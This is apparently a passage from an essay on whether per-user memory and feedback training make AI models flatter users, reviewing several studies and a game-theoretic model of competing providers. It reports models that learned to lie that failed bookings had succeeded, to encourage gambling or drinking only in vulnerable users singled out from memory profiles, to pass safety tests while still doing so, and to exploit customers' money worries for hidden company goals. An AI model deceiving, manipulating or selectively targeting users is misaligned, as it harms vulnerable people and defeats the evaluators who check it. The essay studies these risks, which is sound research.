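The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth. When every user gave ratings that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, because users gave lower ratings when told of the error.

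In the most relevant experiment, simulated users asked for help with problems such as gambling, drinking or anger. Most gave high ratings to sound advice, but a vulnerable minority gave high ratings to responses that encouraged the habit. Even when this minority was 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell the two groups apart because the software put a short profile, labelled "AI memory", before each user's message. The vulnerable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

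To test whether the model was simply reacting to the idea of gullibility, Williams and colleagues ran a version with equal numbers of both kinds of user, whose profiles differed only in favourite colour. The model learned to target people who liked red, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Any stored detail that correlates with uncritical ratings could therefore serve as a cue. In Ana's case, a note that she is new to business might be enough.

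Without memory, the model could still distinguish vulnerable users from others, but less accurately. When both kinds of user started with identical messages and differed only in their later replies, the model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

With those error rates, the company in our example would flatter 75 of the trusting users and 180 of the attentive ones. It would gain $510 but face an 84% chance of exposure and an expected loss of about $3,800. Memory could therefore make selective flattery profitable by preventing mistakes about whom to flatter. This is only an illustration, because the error rates would probably change with the share of vulnerable users.

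Common safety tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the targeting. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to screen out bad training conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking.

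Williams and colleagues also explain why paid raters are harder to exploit than users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. When users give the feedback, it can learn what works on each kind of person.

The experiment shows that training can produce selective behaviour, but it doesn't test per-user reputation as a whole. The researchers trained one set of weights on all users' ratings, and the model used user profiles to determine when to behave differently. They didn't simulate users who returned months later, angry about the advice. The encouragement was also much more harmful than ordinary flattery, such as praise for a coffee cart, and the researchers had instructed the simulated minority to reward it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful when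 all users gave exploitable ratings, so the basic problem wasn't limited to one small model.

Later work shows that finished models can exploit a user's circumstances without any such training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models act as company chatbots with hidden goals, such as persuading an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Fourteen followed the goals, and 12 used the customer's distress or money worries to argue for them. Across the nine open models, saying that money was tight, rather than no issue, made such arguments 10.4 percentage points more common.

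However, those nine models were 3.4 points less likely to exploit a customer's lack of knowledge than to exploit a customer's claim of knowledge. Models may not seek out the people least able to check their advice unless training rewards them for doing so. The newest OpenAI model in the study, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies, so developers can also train models to resist a deployer's instructions.

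### Training on real users' reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot using heart reactions from real users, who gave them to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts, then used its predictions to train the chatbot, along with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

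In a live test, giving hearts a moderate weight in the reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a heavier weight raised it by 28%. The chatbot became more cheerful, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimized too strongly for hearts, it learned to end replies with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" This is good evidence that a model can learn to please users at the expense of other goals, but it isn't direct evidence of flattery, because Han and colleagues didn't measure whether the model agreed with users' mistakes. They also used the same reward for everyone, so anyone could see the farewells and complain about them.

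Pooled feedback doesn't always reward agreement strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets of human preferences between answers. In one, collected from paid crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In Community Alignment, which had raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

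But the results varied widely around these averages. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23.4-point advantage in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, but a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. The preference for agreement was also stronger in conversations where the user seemed closed to disagreement. A model that can't recognise such users learns roughly the average preference, while one with notes about them could learn to agree with them in particular.

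### A separate reward for each user

Developers could go further and train a reward model on each user's own choices. The *SynthesizeMe* method, for example, turns a person's past choices between pairs of answers into a written persona that guides the reward model. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) warns that personalised AI "will learn to say what you, as the user, most want to hear".

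Such a reward model also has little data to learn from. The *SynthesizeMe* tests typically used fewer than 25 comparisons per user. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes another method, warns that a model trained only on one person's past feedback may reinforce her earlier judgements. Having so little data may also make it easier for the assistant to score well without giving her what she really wants. A reward model built from Ana's first happy months would have contained no sign that the praise would harm her.

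Personal rewards wouldn't increase flattery for everyone, though. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows mathematically that training harder against a reward increases sycophancy when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. With a personal reward, one person's ratings decide which answers score highest, rather than everyone's pooled ratings. Someone who rates corrections highly should therefore get more of them, even if most other users prefer praise.

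*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that forcing everyone to use a system built for the majority is also a kind of manipulation. This is a fair point about people who want frank advice and have to write custom instructions to get it. It is less reassuring about Ana, who dislikes criticism and would train her assistant to avoid it.

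We don't know how large either effect would be in practice. When *SynthesizeMe* appeared, academic researchers had no large collection of real people's feedback over hundreds of conversations. Companies may have such data, but none of the studies described here reports comparing flattery between otherwise identical assistants trained on either personal or pooled rewards.

### How competition could make personalisation protective

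Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, use a theoretical model to argue that personalisation can protect users when companies compete for them. In the model, several AI providers want to influence users' decisions for their own reasons. Each provider first commits to a policy for how its assistant will respond in any conversation. Each user then chooses the provider that will help her most, talks to its assistant and makes a decision.

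The model has two versions. In the personalised game, a provider can have a different policy for each user, and users see only the policies that apply to them. In the anonymous game, each provider has one public policy for everyone.

Their main result depends on a condition called Weak Market Alignment, which has two parts:

- a provider's payoff is roughly a sum of separate amounts, one for each user's decision;
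- each user's payoff is roughly a weighted sum of the amounts that different providers get from her decision, and none of the weights is negative.

If F(j,i) is what provider j gets from user i's decision, we can write the condition as:

payoff of provider j ≈ Σᵢ λ(j,i) × F(j,i) + a constant

payoff of user i ≈ Σⱼ w(j,i) × F(j,i) + a constant

The weights λ and w are zero or more. No provider has to want exactly what the user wants. Suppose one company profits when Ana's business earns well and another profits when she keeps her savings safe. Ana cares about both, so a combination of the two companies' interests can match hers even if neither does alone.

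Collina and colleagues prove that under this condition, every equilibrium of the personalised game gives each user nearly as good a result as a perfectly aligned model would if it had only the information the relevant providers share.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ana is doing much worse than this in some equilibrium. Either company could offer her the aligned model's policy, and she would accept it. Other users' policies would stay the same, so the company's income from them wouldn't change. Since this is an equilibrium, neither company can gain from making the offer. Ana's better-informed decision therefore wouldn't increase what either company gets from her. Her own payoff is a positive combination of those two amounts, so it wouldn't increase. This contradicts the assumption that she was doing much worse than she could.

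With a single public policy, the same condition can leave everyone badly off. Collina and colleagues prove this with an example of two providers and two users. Each user tries to guess a number that only the providers know. If a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess nothing and declining to guess 0.01, and there are more than 100 possible numbers, a user with no information does best to decline.

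Provider A gets 0.25 if the first user guesses correctly and 0.75 if the second declines to guess. Provider B gets 0.25 if the second user guesses correctly and 0.75 if the first declines. If either provider publishes the number, both users guess correctly and each provider gets only 0.25. If both withhold it, both users decline and each provider gets 0.75. Neither has a reason to publish, so each user gets 0.01 instead of 1. If the providers could speak to users separately, A would tell the first user the number, B would tell the second, and both users would get 1.

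The bad result requires providers that benefit from keeping some users ignorant. Collina and colleagues show that a single public policy also serves users well if every provider's payoff rises only when users do better and the providers can reveal everything they know. An assistant with one default for everybody can therefore still be useful.

Personalisation also doesn't protect users without competition. Collina and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single adviser who can speak to each person privately exploits each of them by tailoring what it reveals. Ana is protected because a second company can make her a better offer.

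### Whether competition would work against flattery

The theorem's condition may fail for learned flattery. The condition is that providers' interests differ, so that together they cover everything a user cares about. If every developer earns more when Ana feels encouraged and keeps subscribing, they all profit from the same mistake, and no positive combination of their interests includes her interest in keeping her savings.

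Collina and colleagues tested their conditions on survey data, with demographic groups standing in for users and language models for providers. Combinations of several models' answers matched each group's opinions better than any single model's answers, and adding models improved the match. This suggests that models differ usefully in the opinions they express. Survey answers are little evidence of how a company makes money, so the test doesn't show whether the models' developers differ in what they profit from.

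The model also assumes that users can judge which provider helps them most, on the grounds that they can try several assistants and learn how useful each one is. This is plausible for code, which either runs or doesn't, but much less so for advice about a quarrel, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats rated the flattering chatbot more highly.

Jiang and colleagues cite another experiment, by Sabour and colleagues, in which AI advisers had a hidden aim. People's odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, but they still rated the advisers as helpful. If users choose the assistant that seems most helpful, competition may make assistants better at seeming helpful.

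Another assumption is that providers commit to their policies before users choose. Collina and colleagues defend this because training a model takes much longer than choosing one. But a company can change an assistant and keep the assistant's name, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A new assistant also has no notes about Ana, so she can't learn from a week's trial how it would treat her after a year.

Finally, the model assumes that users can switch providers without effort or expense. The proof relies on this, because a better offer has no effect unless Ana accepts it. The guarantee therefore weakens by roughly the effort and expense of moving her history. Some dissatisfied users don't switch at all. Noshin and colleagues found people who stopped conversing with ChatGPT and used it only for practical tasks, which gives a developer less information than a cancelled subscription would.

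### An adviser who is still there when the advice fails

A long relationship with a user gives a company a different reason to be frank, one that doesn't depend on a rival's offer. If the user expects to keep using an assistant that records its advice, both the user and the record will still be there when the advice fails. Ana could open the conversation about the coffee cart eight months later, see that the assistant had never questioned her customer numbers, and cancel her subscription. The company could also connect the cancellation with the advice, which would be hard without a record.

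In the example, losing Ana as a user costs the company $90, or about $39 in today's money if she leaves after eight months. Flattery that brings in $2 today is therefore unprofitable if there is more than about a 5% chance that it will eventually drive her away. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the plan visibly fails, a 20% chance that Ana then traces the failure to the advice, and a 30% chance that she leaves if she makes that connection. The chance of losing her is then 3%, so flattery is profitable. If memory raised the chance that she traces the failure to 60%, the chance of losing her would be 9% and flattery would be unprofitable, even if no other user heard about it.

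Whether per-user reputation restrains learned flattery depends on whether the user can see how the advice turned out. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet formula can check the result within a minute, but a man who takes a model's advice not to apologise to his sister has no similar way to check it, however long he keeps his subscription.

She also has to connect the failure with the advice, which is easier if the software kept a transcript as well as notes about her.

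The company also has to measure success over a long enough period. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for models optimised for people's well-being, observes that affirming replies tend to score well in short evaluations. If a company trains its model on such evaluations, a user's cancellation eight months later costs the company money but doesn't affect what the model learns.

Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model. A user returns or doesn't return after dozens of replies, and it is hard to tell which of them made the difference. They chose hearts as a reward partly because they found that people who gave hearts to a larger share of replies on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active 8 to 14 days later.

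Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, encountered this problem with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of them work. They trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do after a reply, such as disagreeing, gaining an insight or coming back within a certain number of days. They used its predictions to choose between possible replies in simulated conversations, and a separate model estimated whether the user would return.

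Choosing replies by their predicted effect on whether users would return raised estimated retention by less than half as much as using a mixture of 26 signals, because the predictions hardly differed from one reply to another. Choosing replies only by how likely users were to agree with them achieved 95% of the mixture's gain, but the simulated users also wrote shorter messages and disclosed less about themselves. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a form of sycophancy.

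A company that measures whether users return over days or weeks may therefore still reward flattery, which may be one of the easiest ways to bring them back. The evidence is limited because it comes from simulated users of one company's product, and people can agree with a reply because it is right rather than because it flatters them. Zhu and colleagues trained the version they released on a mixture of signals that included signs of benefit to the user, and it improved retention among real users. This suggests that developers can do better than relying on return alone.

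Extending the measure to a year would catch some failures, but it could also reward manipulation. A model that learned to keep Ana as a user for a year might do so by giving good advice or by making her reluctant to decide anything without it. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training on long conversations improve, although their own attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to show this.

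A better measure would be how the advice turned out. With memory, the assistant could ask Ana in the cart's second month how many customers she was getting and compare the answer with her estimate. The developer could then reward the assistant for predicting the shortfall, even if Ana hadn't liked the advice at the time.

### The conditions that decide the matter

Per-user reputation can restrain flattery or encourage it, depending on four conditions:

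| Condition | Restrains flattery | Encourages flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Can the user verify the advice? | She learns how it turned out and connects the result with the advice | She judges it by how it felt |
| Can she leave? | A rival can take over her history, and its advice differs | Moving is costly, or rivals flatter her too |
| Can others see how the assistant treats her? | Auditors can test it with realistic histories | Only she sees her answers |
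| Over what period does the developer measure success? | Long enough for bad advice to fail | A session, or a few days |

Verification matters most for the user's own decisions, because freedom to leave doesn't help someone who sees no reason to go. A programmer who runs the assistant's code finds out at once whether it works and can give the same task to a rival. Her private opinion is enough to discipline the company, even if the company measures success over a week and nobody else sees her conversations.

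Ana's business plan is a harder case. She could have verified the advice only after eight months, so her opinion could hold the company accountable only if the company measured success over at least that period. The systems described above for learning from live feedback measure success over days or weeks. Over such short periods, a history with one user gives a model more opportunity to learn what she likes hearing than what helped her.

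When the user can never verify the advice, as in many family quarrels, a longer-term measure doesn't help either, so someone else has to check how the assistant treats users like her. Jiang and colleagues' specially trained detectors identified manipulative sales pitches with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, but they did worse on kinds of vulnerability they hadn't met in training. Judging whether a pitch came from the company's instructions also became unreliable when those instructions told the assistant to hide its goal. Comparing answers across donated histories would be a better test, because an auditor could see whether the assistant advised an apology only to people whose notes say they welcome criticism.
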